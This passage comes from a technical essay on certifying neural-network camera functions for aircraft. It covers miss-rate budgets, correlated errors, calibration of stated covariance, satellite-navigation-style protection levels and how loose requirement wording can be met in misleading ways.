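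Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. In tests, the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one, which is a recall of at least 0.9. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for differences between performance in tests and in service. Pai also uses this gap to calculate how many test images the developer needs.

A very loose requirement on the network is thus enough to meet a fairly strict one on the system, mainly because of the confirmation rule. That rule would be easy to abuse. If 5 detections were enough to confirm a sign, the limit on *p* would rise to about 0.17. If one were enough, it would rise to 0.49, and a network that missed almost half of all images would pass. Requiring fewer detections would also cause more false warnings, which the derivation leaves out by assuming that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign.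 Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

Pai describes the 2 × 10⁻⁴ as "per flight" and "per taxi operation", but it is a budget per sign, because it comes from dividing a budget per flight by two signs per flight. If a flight with two signs had to meet 2 × 10⁻⁴ in total, the highest acceptable *p* would be 0.111 instead of 0.124. The requirement of 0.1 satisfies both readings. Dmitriev and colleagues had accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with confirmation on 5 detections. With these values, the binomial formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which equals the budget for a whole flight.

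Another of Pai's requirements limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the proportion of misses among the 12 images, to 0.187, which is the expected proportion plus one standard deviation. The wording is unclear about whether this limit applies to every sign or to the average over many signs. If it applies to every sign, it permits only 2 misses in 12, although the confirmation rule tolerates 6, and a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would violate it on 11% of signs. If it applies to the average, the same network would easily meet it.

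### When images fail together

The binomial formula is valid only if a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. In this system the aircraft moves about 1.5 m between images, so low sun or a dirty lens that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. The table shows what happens if misses come in groups while the miss rate stays at 0.1 per image.

| Images that fail together | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
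|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 times |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 18 times |
| All 12 | 0.1 | 500 times |

Even failures that come in pairs, each pair lasting a fifth of a second, would violate the requirement. If all 12 images fail together, the extra images add nothing, and the network would need a recall of 0.9998 instead of 0.9.

Pai acknowledges that the condition for using the formula "is not met". The images are a correlated series from one camera and the network responds to each in a fixed way, so its misses are correlated too. Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only serves to set the requirements. The developer may not use it to verify them, and has to test the component on realistic sequences of correlated images. Pai also argues that random misses are a middle case between a network that is always right and one that is consistently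 wrong, so any network that testers show to meet all the requirements will also meet the safety target.

This defence works because the requirements include the original one, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign. A component that passes a direct test of that requirement is good enough, however its misses are distributed. The defence doesn't work for the recall requirement alone. A network that misses every tenth sign in all 12 images has a recall of 0.9 and passes, although it misses signs 500 times as often as the limit allows. If a network finds each sign only in the six nearest images, its recall is 0.5 and it fails, although the system would confirm every sign. This second pattern is quite plausible because distant signs are smaller. Recall per image is a reasonable target for a developer during training, but the safety case has to rest on the requirement per sign.

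### Hours, approaches and outputs

The approach function has the same problem with 2,400 images instead of 12. Suppose that its hazard analysis, like ONERA's, has a hazardous failure condition, a second independent source of position, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour on misleading output from each source. The function operates for two minutes, a thirtieth of an hour, so the probability of a misleading output during an approach can be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. If outputs fail independently, dividing by 2,400 gives a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per output.

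Putting that last figure into a requirement would mean asking for a network that is wrong about once in 700 million images. The figure is this strict only because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If errors last longer, the same limit per approach allows many more bad outputs.

| How misleading outputs occur | Share of outputs that may be misleading |
|---|---|
| One at a time, independently | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
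| In bursts of 240 (12 seconds) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| For the whole approach | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

All three rows meet the same limit per approach, yet they differ by a factor of 2,400, so the requirement has to state the limit per approach. A scattered error may be less dangerous than a long one because the aircraft has no time to follow it. To get credit for that, the engineers have to define a misleading output as one that lasts longer than a stated time.

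The conversion above also treats 10⁻⁴ as a rate per hour of the function's operation, whereas the FAA's average covers all the hours the fleet flies. Under the FAA's average, 10⁻⁴ per flight hour would allow 10⁻⁴ per approach on a one-hour flight with one approach, which is 30 times the converted value. On a ten-hour flight, it would allow 10⁻³.

The fleet average is the conventional reading, but it makes the same function acceptable on a long-haul aircraft and unacceptable on a short-haul one. The figure of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ is the cautious choice for a function that a manufacturer might install on either. The FAA's landing criteria avoid the problem because their limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ are per landing. Failures of the landing equipment do require a duration, which the criteria define. For equipment that can complete a landing after a failure, it is the average time from a height of 200 feet to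 touchdown.

### Whether software can have a failure probability

All of these calculations assign software a probability of being wrong, which conventional certification avoids. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). It also omits guidance on predicting reliability from factors such as a program's structure or the rate at which developers find defects, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results (reproduced in Holloway, 2015, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*). Fault trees for aircraft therefore normally include probabilities for hardware failures but not for software mistakes.

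Pai departs from this practice for the network and keeps to it for the conventional code around it. The argument starts by accepting that the network is deterministic. Once training is over, the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. But the images arrive in an unpredictable order, some kinds more often than others. The probability of failure is then the total probability of the images that the network gets wrong:

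P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), summed over all possible images x

where P(x) is how often image x occurs in service, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the network fails only on signs with the sun directly behind them, and these make up 1% of the signs that aircraft meet, its failure probability is 1%. Nothing in the software is random.

DO-178C does not really contradict this. It rejects failure rates inferred from the development level or development records, whereas Pai's probability depends on the network's answers to representative inputs. There is also a practical reason to treat the network differently from ordinary code: engineers correct the mistakes they find in code, but a network with a recall of 0.9 satisfies its requirement while missing one image in ten. A safety analysis that left out those misses would be wrong.

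Daniels and Tudor object to assigning failure probabilities to any software, mainly because the probability of success is rarely the same each time a program runs. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail the next time, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run without failure for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and then failed on the next leap day. They add that software defects cluster in a few components, and that a small change in how people use a program can have catastrophic results, citing the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed with software from Ariane 4. A test result also applies only to the version tested, so any change to the software means starting the tests again.

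Two replies appeared the same year. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake in sampling, since a proper test would include all the dates on which the program will run. They agree that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. But they point out that engineers eventually used statistical testing to show that the emergency shutdown software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor met its target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. They also note that Daniels and Tudor defend DO-178C by citing nearly 30 years of good service, which is itself a statistical argument.

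*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives three conditions for using the simple statistics: an engineer must define a trial with a clear start and two possible outcomes, the probability of success must be the same in every trial, and the result must not depend on earlier trials. The example with the counter breaks the last condition because earlier runs change the counter. Resetting the memory before each trial would fix this.

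By these rules, a single camera image is a poor choice of trial. A network without memory meets the condition about resetting, but successive images are not independent because they share the same light, runway and dirt on the lens. A whole approach is much better, if the software clears any stored tracking data beforehand. Approaches are not fully independent either, since ten landings at one airport on one hazy afternoon share the haze. Sizewell B is an easier case because demands on a reactor's protection system may be a year apart and the target there is 300 times looser than 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

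The objection about changing use is the most serious one for a vision function. Suppose a network gives misleading outputs on 1 approach in a million by day and 20 in a million at dusk. For an operator that makes 5% of its landings at dusk, the average is about 2 in a million, which is within the limit of 3.3 in a million. For an operator that makes half its landings at dusk, the same software averages 10.5 in a million, which exceeds the limit. Pai concedes that the miss rate can change if the inputs drift, and the remedy is to describe carefully the operating conditions and how often each occurs. Because the failure probability depends on these conditions as well as on the network, a requirement that states the probability without them is incomplete.

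The approach function's accuracy requirement already applies separately to sunny and overcast skies, but its requirement on misleading outputs does not. An engineer can either specify the expected mix of conditions, which the manufacturer can't control once it has sold the aircraft, or apply the limit to each condition. The stricter version reads:

- *Misleading outputs.* On runways at least 45 m wide, the probability that an approach contains a usable output with a lateral error above 10 m shall be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ under sunny skies, and at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ under overcast skies. An approach is one continuous run from 4.8 to 0.6 km before the threshold.

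## Error covariance as a required output

The approach function's requirement on stated uncertainty still allows the function to output the same matrix for every image in a test group. It also checks only the sideways error and doesn't define what the numbers in the matrix should equal. That definition has to come first, because engineers use "error covariance" for three different quantities.

- **Computed covariance.** The software derives it from an assumed pixel error and the geometry of the scene, as described earlier.
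- **Predicted covariance.** A neural network looks at the image and outputs a standard deviation with each corner, having learned on which kinds of image it tends to be wrong.
- **Actual spread.** Testers compare many outputs with the reference truth and measure how large the errors were.

The function can report a computed covariance, a predicted one or a mixture of the two, and the requirement must specify that the reported covariance match the actual spread of the errors.

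Testers cannot check a covariance matrix from one image, because the image produces only one error. If the stated standard deviation is 2 m, errors of 3 m and 0.1 m are both quite possible. A covariance requirement therefore applies to a set of outputs, and its value depends heavily on how the engineer chooses the set.

Covariance, as textbooks define it, measures spread around the average error, so a function that always places the aircraft exactly 3 m too far right has a covariance of zero. The requirement should specify that errors are measured from the true position, so that a constant error counts in full. Boniol and colleagues call a similar property "consistency", meaning that the true position lies within the range defined by the stated bias and variance. They consider consistency very difficult to assess for visual odometry because position depends non-linearly on the image and wrong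 matches fall outside the error model.

### Testing a stated covariance

Stated uncertainty is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as it implies. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, write the condition for a single quantity as

Pr( ξ ≤ q(p, ρ) ) ≈ ρ, for every ρ between 0 and 1

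where ξ is the true value, p is the distribution that the function states, and q(p, ρ) is the value below which p places a fraction ρ of the probability. The true value should fall below the stated 10% point in 10% of cases, below the stated midpoint in half of them, and so on.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a function that outputs an uncertainty of 5 m for every image is calibrated if 5 m is its typical error. Sharpness measures how narrow the stated uncertainty is. For one axis, it is the standard deviation. For a position, the 2024 paper uses the volume of the region within one standard deviation, which is (4/3)π·σ₁σ₂σ₃ for three uncorrelated axes.

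To test all three axes at once, engineers use the normalised squared error:

q = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where e is the list of errors and Σ is the stated covariance matrix. Suppose the function states standard deviations of 2 m, 1 m and 4 m, with no correlation, and the errors turn out to be 3 m, 1 m and 4 m. Then

q = (3/2)² + (1/1)² + (4/4)² = 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25

If the matrix is right and the errors are Gaussian, q follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one per axis. Its average is 3, and 95% of its values are below 7.81, so 4.25 is unremarkable. If the function had reported standard deviations half as large, the same errors would have given a q of 17. With a correct matrix, q is that large or larger only about 7 times in 10,000.

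The off-diagonal numbers also affect the result. With the matrix from the earlier two-axis example (variances of 5 sideways and 1 in height, covariance 2), an error of 3 m right and 1 m up gives q = 2, while 3 m right and 1 m down gives q = 26, far above the two-axis 95% limit of 5.99. A tester who used only the diagonal would get q = 2.8 for both.

The average of q can be correct even when the matrices are wrong. Suppose a function outputs half the true variance a third of the time and double the true variance the rest of the time. The values of q average 6 on the overconfident third and 1.5 elsewhere, so the overall average is exactly 3. About 91% of the q values fall below 7.81, so a check on that share would catch the problem.

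The term "95% region" is also ambiguous, so the requirement has to specify which region it means. The limit of 7.81 defines an ellipsoid. The 2024 paper instead uses a box aligned with the axes of the matrix, which for three axes means an error of at most 2.39 standard deviations on each. Both regions contain 95% of Gaussian errors, but an error of two standard deviations on all three axes is inside the box and outside the ellipsoid (q = 12).

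### How a network learns to state its uncertainty

Nobody can label an image with the correct uncertainty. Engineers label only the true corner positions, and the network learns the uncertainty from a loss function, the score that training tries to make as small as possible. The usual choice is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one corner, as Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, write it, the loss is

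L = ½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + ½ ln |Σ| + ln 2π

where r is the gap in pixels between the labelled and the predicted corner, and Σ is the 2×2 covariance matrix that the network states for it.

The ½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r term is half the normalised squared error, and it punishes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. The network could shrink it by always stating an enormous uncertainty, but ½ ln |Σ| grows as the matrix grows. The constant ln 2π has no effect on training. For a 2-pixel error in one coordinate, and leaving out the constant, the balance looks like this:

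| Stated standard deviation | Error term | Size term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 8.00 | −0.69 | 7.31 |
| 2 pixels | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 8 pixels | 0.03 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. The error on a new image is unknown, so the network can at best output the typical error on training images that look similar.

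In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied this method to runway corners. They used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. They trained three standard image networks, adding a small stage that converts the network's internal map of the image into corner coordinates. The mean error was 0.80 pixels with ResNet18, 0.65 with ResNet50 and 0.50 with EfficientNet B5, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels with a conventional output stage.

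These are pixels of the cropped image. If the runway did not fit into the crop, the researchers halved the resolution until it did. A runway 1,000 pixels across needs three halvings, so an error of 0.8 pixels in the crop corresponds to 6.4 pixels in the original. "Sub-pixel precision" therefore corresponds to different angles at different distances, and a requirement in pixels would have to specify whether it means pixels of the crop or of the original image.

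The researchers checked calibration only for the ResNet18 version. Its stated standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing these values by about 20%. An error of that size has little effect near the middle of the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the stated one, about 90% of errors fall within two stated standard deviations instead of 95%. The effect is much larger farther out. If the stated standard deviation is 2 m and the true one is 2.4 m, Gaussian errors exceed the 10 m alert limit about 3 times in 100,000, instead of the 6 times in 10 million expected at 2 m. The 20% figure also comes from the validation images, so another airport may need a different correction.

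The loss function printed in the 2025 paper lacks the ½ in front of ln |Σ|. A network that minimised it exactly would learn half the true variance, and its standard deviations would need to be increased by 41%. The paper reports an increase of 20%, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed formula, but a developer who copied the formula would train an overconfident network.

### From pixels to metres

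The requirement is in metres, so the software has to convert the uncertainty of the corners into an uncertainty of position. Both Valentin's group and Klushyn's use the same first-order formula:

Σ_position ≈ (Jᵀ Σ_pixels⁻¹ J)⁻¹

The matrix J contains the number of pixels each corner would move if the aircraft moved one metre along each axis. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, 2 km from a runway 45 m wide. Its orientation is known, its camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and each of the two near corners has an independent error of 1 pixel. Moving 1 m sideways shifts both corners by 1 pixel. Averaging the two corners reduces the error to 0.71 pixels, so the sideways standard deviation is 0.71 m. Moving 1 m forward widens the runway in the image by only 0.0225 pixels. The error in the width is 1.41 pixels, so the standard deviation along the approach is 63 m. At 1 km, the two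 standard deviations fall to 0.35 m and 16 m.

The calculation assumes that corner errors are independent, which is doubtful. The 2024 paper reports that errors in real measurements are sometimes correlated across corners, and simulates this with a correlation of 0.7. When the software ignored the correlation, its stated uncertainty became smaller and overconfident. In the two-corner example, a correlation of 0.7 raises the true sideways standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.92 m, because the errors average out less. It lowers the true standard deviation along the approach from 63 to 34 m, because errors that move both corners together leave the width unchanged. With a covariance matrix that assumes independence, the average normalised squared error is 1.7 for the sideways axis and 0.3 for the other. The total of 2.0 is exactly the value for a correct two-axis matrix, so a test of the average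 alone would pass this function although its sideways uncertainty is too small.

Valentin and colleagues fed the position estimates from one real landing approach into a Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements with a model of the aircraft's motion. The filter roughly halved the stated uncertainty, and each axis stayed calibrated on its own. The three axes together did not, because the filter introduced errors into the off-diagonal covariance terms. A requirement therefore needs calibration tests for each axis and for all three together.

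Orientation makes a bigger difference than either. In simulations by Bruvik and colleagues with four corners and 1 pixel of noise, the protection levels at 2 km for sideways position and height were 24 to 52 m when the camera also had to estimate the aircraft's orientation. They fell to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height when orientation was supplied externally. A protection level is several standard deviations wide and allows for a faulty corner, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.71 m above. Only the lower figures are within a 10 m alert limit, so a function with that limit practically needs an external source of orientation, such as the aircraft's inertial system.

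But the formula treats that orientation as exact. If the camera's mounting is 0.1° out of line, every sideways position at 2 km is wrong by 3.5 m, five times the stated standard deviation, and the error cannot be detected from the image. The requirement has to cover the whole chain, including the mounting, or the developer could meet it with a covariance matrix that describes only the network's errors.

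### Uncertainty added to a finished network

In a study published in July 2026, Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, worked with YOLO-Pose models, a family of fast networks that find objects and marked points on them in a single pass. They froze a trained network and added small parts that predict a 2×2 covariance matrix for each point. This leaves the original predictions unchanged, which is attractive in aviation because a developer who has already validated the network doesn't have to validate those predictions again. A final step multiplies the matrices for each type of point by a constant chosen on separate calibration images.

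They first tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, where the points are people's joints. For one of their larger models, scaling the matrices on the assumption of Gaussian errors reduced the average mismatch between stated and actual error size from 15% to 8%, but increased the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Two testers using different measures could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on a requirement worded only as "calibration shall improve".

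The cause was heavy tails: very large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A few huge errors inflate the variance, so most errors are small relative to it. The researchers attribute the heavy tails partly to the loss used to train the network to place points. That loss has a ceiling, so once a point is far from its label, moving it farther adds almost nothing to the loss, and training does little to correct it. When they replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, which has an adjustable tail, the coverage gap fell to 0.2 points.

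The landing experiments used more than a million real images, taken by onboard cameras at several airports by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. Each sequence starts about 6 km from the threshold and continues to touchdown, and differential GPS provides the reference position. The experiments used Gaussian covariance matrices because the navigation filter takes them as input. In the image, coverage was close to ideal and the predicted variances agreed well with the actual errors. The fit was better than on COCO, probably because runways vary less than people.

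Klushyn and colleagues report that the position covariances were less accurately calibrated than the pixel covariances. They say this is because small pixel errors at long range cause large position errors that the first-order formula doesn't describe well, and because the formula ignores errors in the camera's own calibration. They leave end-to-end calibration to later work. This is good evidence against accepting a pixel test in place of a position test, because a supplier could present an excellent calibration curve for the corners even if the matrix that reaches the navigation filter is wrong.

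### Fog and other minorities

The landing study includes a sequence in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which differed from the training data. The network failed in several frames, and its stated covariances did not consistently reflect the failures. This is expected from the training method, because the network can only learn about errors that occur on its training images, and those did not include errors caused by fog. Valentin and colleagues (2025) also warn that a network may be highly confident and severely wrong on unfamiliar images.

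An average over all conditions easily hides such a failure. Suppose 98% of the outputs come from clear air, where the stated standard deviation is correct, and 2% from fog, where the errors are three times as large as stated. In fog, half of the errors exceed two stated standard deviations. Over the whole set, 94.5% of the errors are within that limit, so the function passes a requirement that 93% to 97% of them be.

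The approach function's operating conditions require visibility of at least 8 km, which excludes fog but allows haze at 9 km. They also allow a sun only 6° above the horizon. If the test set contains few images of either, the same arithmetic applies to them. Distance deserves separate treatment too, because a distant runway is a small object, and on COCO, Klushyn and colleagues found worse calibration for small objects until they gave those objects more weight in training.

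The outputs have to be grouped by conditions that can be measured independently of the function. Grouping them by predicted uncertainty, as some calibration measures do, doesn't help much. If the function outputs the same small covariance in haze and in clear air, the hazy and clear images end up in the same group.

### An accurate matrix or a safe one

A safety engineer may prefer a covariance matrix that is deliberately too large. Satellite navigation has a well-developed version of this idea, called overbounding. A simple distribution overbounds the real errors if, on each side of the centre, it gives at least as much probability as they do to errors beyond any given distance. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* credits the concept to DeCleene in 2000 and explains why it is needed. A receiver's position error is a weighted sum of the errors in its measured distances to the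 satellites, and those errors can be biased, lopsided or heavy-tailed. If each of them has an overbound, engineers can bound the position error without knowing the exact distributions.

The bound is usually a standard deviation multiplied by a "K-factor", as Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* describes. For Gaussian errors and a 10⁻⁷ probability of exceeding the bound, K is about 5.3. Whether the bound holds at that probability depends on the far tail of the error distribution, and a test of 95% coverage provides no evidence about that tail.

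In the 2024 paper's simulation of long-tailed noise, three quarters of the errors come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and one quarter from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. If these are sideways errors in metres, their overall standard deviation is 1.73 m, but a Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 3 m to overbound them everywhere, including in the tail.

| Stated standard deviation | Errors within two of them | Errors beyond five, compared with a Gaussian |
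|---|---|---|
| 1.73 m (accurate) | 93.8% | 1,700 times as many |
| 3 m (overbound) | 98.9% | a quarter as many |

No single figure can pass the 93% to 97% test and also be safe in the tail. The accurate figure is far too optimistic in the tail, and the overbound is too large to pass the test. The overbound would also make navigation worse. If satellite navigation were truly as accurate as the camera, the filter should weight them equally, but stating 3 m for the camera would give the camera a quarter of the weight.

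Better-fitting overbounds reduce the conflict. Gaussian overbounds rely on a large standard deviation to cover heavy tails (*Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors (2026)*). *Jackknife ARAIM (2025)* fits one Gaussian to the core and another to the tails, which gives a tighter bound that is still conservative. Neither paper's method transfers directly to a camera, because position error is only approximately a weighted sum of pixel errors. Simple inflation of the kind suggested for the LARD network also has a known weakness, because inflation factors taken from sampled data give no guarantee at the required probabilities (Inside GNSS, *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*).

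It is sensible to require two separate outputs, an accurate covariance matrix for the navigation filter and a conservative bound to compare with the alert limit. If one matrix is used for both, the developer will tune it for whichever use is tested.

Even an accurate covariance matrix can make the filter overconfident if errors persist from one output to the next. A filter that receives 20 outputs in a second, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, and treats them as independent will compute a standard deviation of 0.45 m for the position. If all 20 share the same error, the true standard deviation is still 2 m. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* addresses the same problem for satellite navigation by estimating from samples how long errors last. In their filter experiment, Valentin and colleagues used at most one output per second, an interval at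 which the correlation had fallen below a third of its maximum. Klushyn and colleagues compute each position from a single image, without smoothing, to keep successive outputs independent. This prevents the software from adding correlation but does not remove the correlation between the images themselves.

### The requirement rewritten

The new requirement needs three definitions.

- **Error** is the reported position minus the reference position on each axis, without subtracting the average error.
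- **Normalised squared error** is eᵀ(Σ + R)⁻¹e, where R is the covariance of the reference's own errors. The satellite reference has a standard deviation of about 0.15 m. Leaving it out would raise the sideways part by 18% when the function states 0.35 m.
- **Covariance test groups** are the 18 existing groups (two kinds of sky, three distance bands, three sideways bands), plus one for haze, with visibility of 8 to 15 km, and one for low sun, 5° to 15° above the horizon.

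The requirement on stated uncertainty then becomes:

1. *Matrix.* With each usable output, the function shall supply a 3×3 error covariance matrix in the runway frame, covering all sources of error, including the camera's mounting and the runway database.
2. *Each axis.* In each covariance test group, the error on each axis shall be at most twice its standard deviation, calculated from Σ + R, for between 93% and 97% of usable outputs.
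3. *All axes together.* In each covariance test group, the normalised squared error shall be at most 7.81 for between 93% and 97% of usable outputs, and its average shall be between 2.7 and 3.3.
4. *Persistence.* The developer shall state how long it takes for the correlation between successive errors to fall below one third. The navigation filter shall not treat outputs closer together than this as independent.
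5. *Use.* No other function shall use the matrix to calculate a probability below 5%.

The percentages and ranges are illustrative. Testers should count one output per second, because 20 nearly identical errors are not independent evidence. The sideways axis needs no separate sharpness limit. The accuracy requirement already keeps 95% of sideways errors within 3 m, so a calibrated standard deviation is roughly 1.5 m or less. Height and distance will need a sharpness limit until they have their own accuracy requirements.

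A function that outputs the same covariance matrix for every image now fails if haze or low sun makes its errors noticeably larger. It can still output one matrix for all the images within a group. An engineer could forbid that by requiring the function's matrices to achieve a lower average log-likelihood loss than the best single matrix for the group, but this would also fail a function whose errors within the group really do have the same covariance. As it stands, the requirement makes the matrix correct for each named condition, but does not make it grow for the one image in a thousand on which the function makes a large error in good light.

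## Detecting erroneous output by high covariance

ONERA's second example requirement, "any erroneous output is detected by a high covariance", deals with individual large errors. Four of its words need definitions before anyone can test it.

- **Any** allows no exceptions. It covers fog, night and the wrong runway, and a single miss in a billion landings would violate it.
- **Erroneous** has no threshold, although every position is wrong by some amount.
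- **Detected** leaves out the detector and the deadline. A covariance matrix is only a set of numbers, so some part of the software has to compare it with a limit and warn the aircraft. A warning that arrives a minute late is useless.
- **High** has no value, and it doesn't identify which number in the matrix must be high.

Satellite navigation engineers faced the same questions decades ago. Their answers for the last three words transfer fairly well to a camera, but their answer for "any" is harder to apply.

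### Terms from satellite navigation

*Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online reference on satellite navigation, defines the main terms. The alert limit is the largest error allowed without an alert, and the time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of an excessive error and the alert. Nobody on board knows the actual error, so the receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a stated small probability. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system is unavailable for that operation, even if the position is perfect.

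Sources define "hazardously misleading information" differently, so an engineer who uses the term has to specify which definition applies. Navipedia uses it for an error above the alert limit while the system is available, which the approach function's requirements call a misleading output. A National Academies paper on WAAS, the North American system that checks and corrects GPS signals, uses it for any error above the protection level, however small.

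Engineers compare errors with protection levels on the Stanford diagram. Each output is a point, with the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The two are equal on the diagonal. Below it, the error exceeds the protection level, so the bound has failed. The regions below are for an alert limit of 10 m.

| Actual error | Protection level | Region |
|---|---|---|
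| 3 m | 8 m | Normal operation |
| 9 m | 8 m | Misleading information: the bound has failed, but the error is below the alert limit |
| 12 m | 8 m | Hazardously misleading information |
| 12 m | 14 m | Unavailable, and rightly so |
| 3 m | 14 m | Unavailable, although the position was good |

Only a tester with reference truth can draw this diagram. In flight, the software can compute the protection level but not the error. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) therefore contain two separate tests, as *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains. The designer must show that, in any approach, the probability that the error exceeds the protection level for more than 5.2 consecutive seconds is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. The aircraft's receiver only compares the protection level with the alert limit.

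The designer's test is stricter than counting errors above the alert limit, and it suits a camera well. Close to the runway, a 4 m error with a 2 m protection level is harmless, but it shows that the bound is faulty long before anyone sees a 10 m error.

A diagram without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A receiver combines many satellites, so good bounds on most of them can mask a wrong bound on one. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson et al., 2006) recomputes the error and protection level for every combination of four or more satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram for a European test system had no failures, while the diagram for all combinations had a huge number. Testers could do the same with runway corners. If the aircraft's orientation is known, two corners are enough to compute a position, so four corners give 11 combinations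 per image.

### A value for "high"

For Gaussian errors, the protection level is the stated standard deviation multiplied by a factor K, which depends on the permitted probability and the number of independent errors in an approach. Roturier and colleagues report that the ICAO method treats satellite errors as independent after 360 seconds, a figure based on ionospheric corrections, so a 150-second approach counts as one sample.

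The camera function's approach lasts 120 seconds and has a limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. If it too counts as one independent error, then

K = Φ⁻¹(1 − 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ / 2) ≈ 4.65

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The division by 2 is there because the error can be to either side. With a stated lateral deviation of 2.0 m, the protection level is 9.3 m and the output is usable. With 2.2 m, it is 10.2 m and the function withholds the output. "High" therefore means a lateral standard deviation above 10 / 4.65 = 2.15 m.

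Assuming one independent error per approach is optimistic for a camera, but the result depends only weakly on this assumption. If errors last 12 seconds, an approach contains ten independent errors, K rises to 5.1 and the threshold falls to 1.96 m. Even with 2,400 independent errors, K is only about 6.1.

Errors in the stated standard deviation matter far more. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, roughly the correction Valentin and colleagues suggested for their runway network, the protection level covers only 3.9 true standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding it rises about 32-fold, from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

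The shape of the error distribution matters as much. In the earlier example of long-tailed errors, the accurate standard deviation of 1.73 m gives a protection level of 8.0 m, so the function treats the output as usable. But those errors exceed 10 m about twice in 10,000, which is 65 times the allowed rate. The overbound of 3 m gives a protection level of 14 m, so the function correctly withholds the output. ONERA's wording nevertheless relies on a single covariance for both navigation and warning.

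### The cost in availability

ONERA's requirement is that an erroneous output must have a high covariance, but a good output may have one too. A function that reports a standard deviation of 100 m for every image therefore satisfies it, so the approach function's availability rule (95% of outputs usable on 99% of approaches) is also needed.

This rule limits how cautious the developer can be. In the earlier example with two runway corners, a 1-pixel corner error gives a lateral deviation of 1.7 m at 4.8 km, where the function starts.

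| Stated corner error | Protection level at 4.8 km | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pixel | 7.9 m | Usable throughout |
| 1.2 pixels | 9.5 m | Usable throughout |
| 1.5 pixels | 11.8 m | Withheld until 4.05 km |

The developer can widen the stated errors by about a quarter without reducing availability. With a stated error of 1.5 pixels, the function withholds the first 18% of its outputs and fails the availability requirement on every approach. It would then need a longer lens, a more accurate network or a shorter operating range.

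An availability requirement also doesn't limit how the missing outputs are distributed. The permitted 5% could be one gap of six seconds or 120 separate brief gaps, and an autopilot may cope with one much better than with the other. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists continuity as a separate criterion because a service has to be predictable as well as usually present.

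### The argument behind the requirement

With numbers in place, ONERA's requirement rests on a short argument.

1. Every cause of a lateral error above 10 m also raises the stated deviation.
2. Whenever it does so, the stated deviation ends up above 2.15 m.
3. Therefore the function withholds every output with an error above 10 m.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false even for a perfect covariance. If the standard deviation really is 2.0 m, about 6 outputs in 10 million have an error above 10 m, and the function reports them as usable. The outputs it withholds are also mostly correct. At a correctly stated standard deviation of 2.2 m, only 5 or 6 in a million have an error above 10 m. "Detected" is the wrong word because a high covariance identifies conditions in which large errors are more likely, not the errors themselves.

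That weakness is tolerable because the engineer can calculate the probability and include it in the limit. If the first premise fails, the engineer cannot do this. Boniol and colleagues were aware of the danger, since they name a wrongly estimated covariance as a cause of undetected errors in the odometer. The requirement relies on the covariance to reveal errors, including those that arise because the covariance is wrong.

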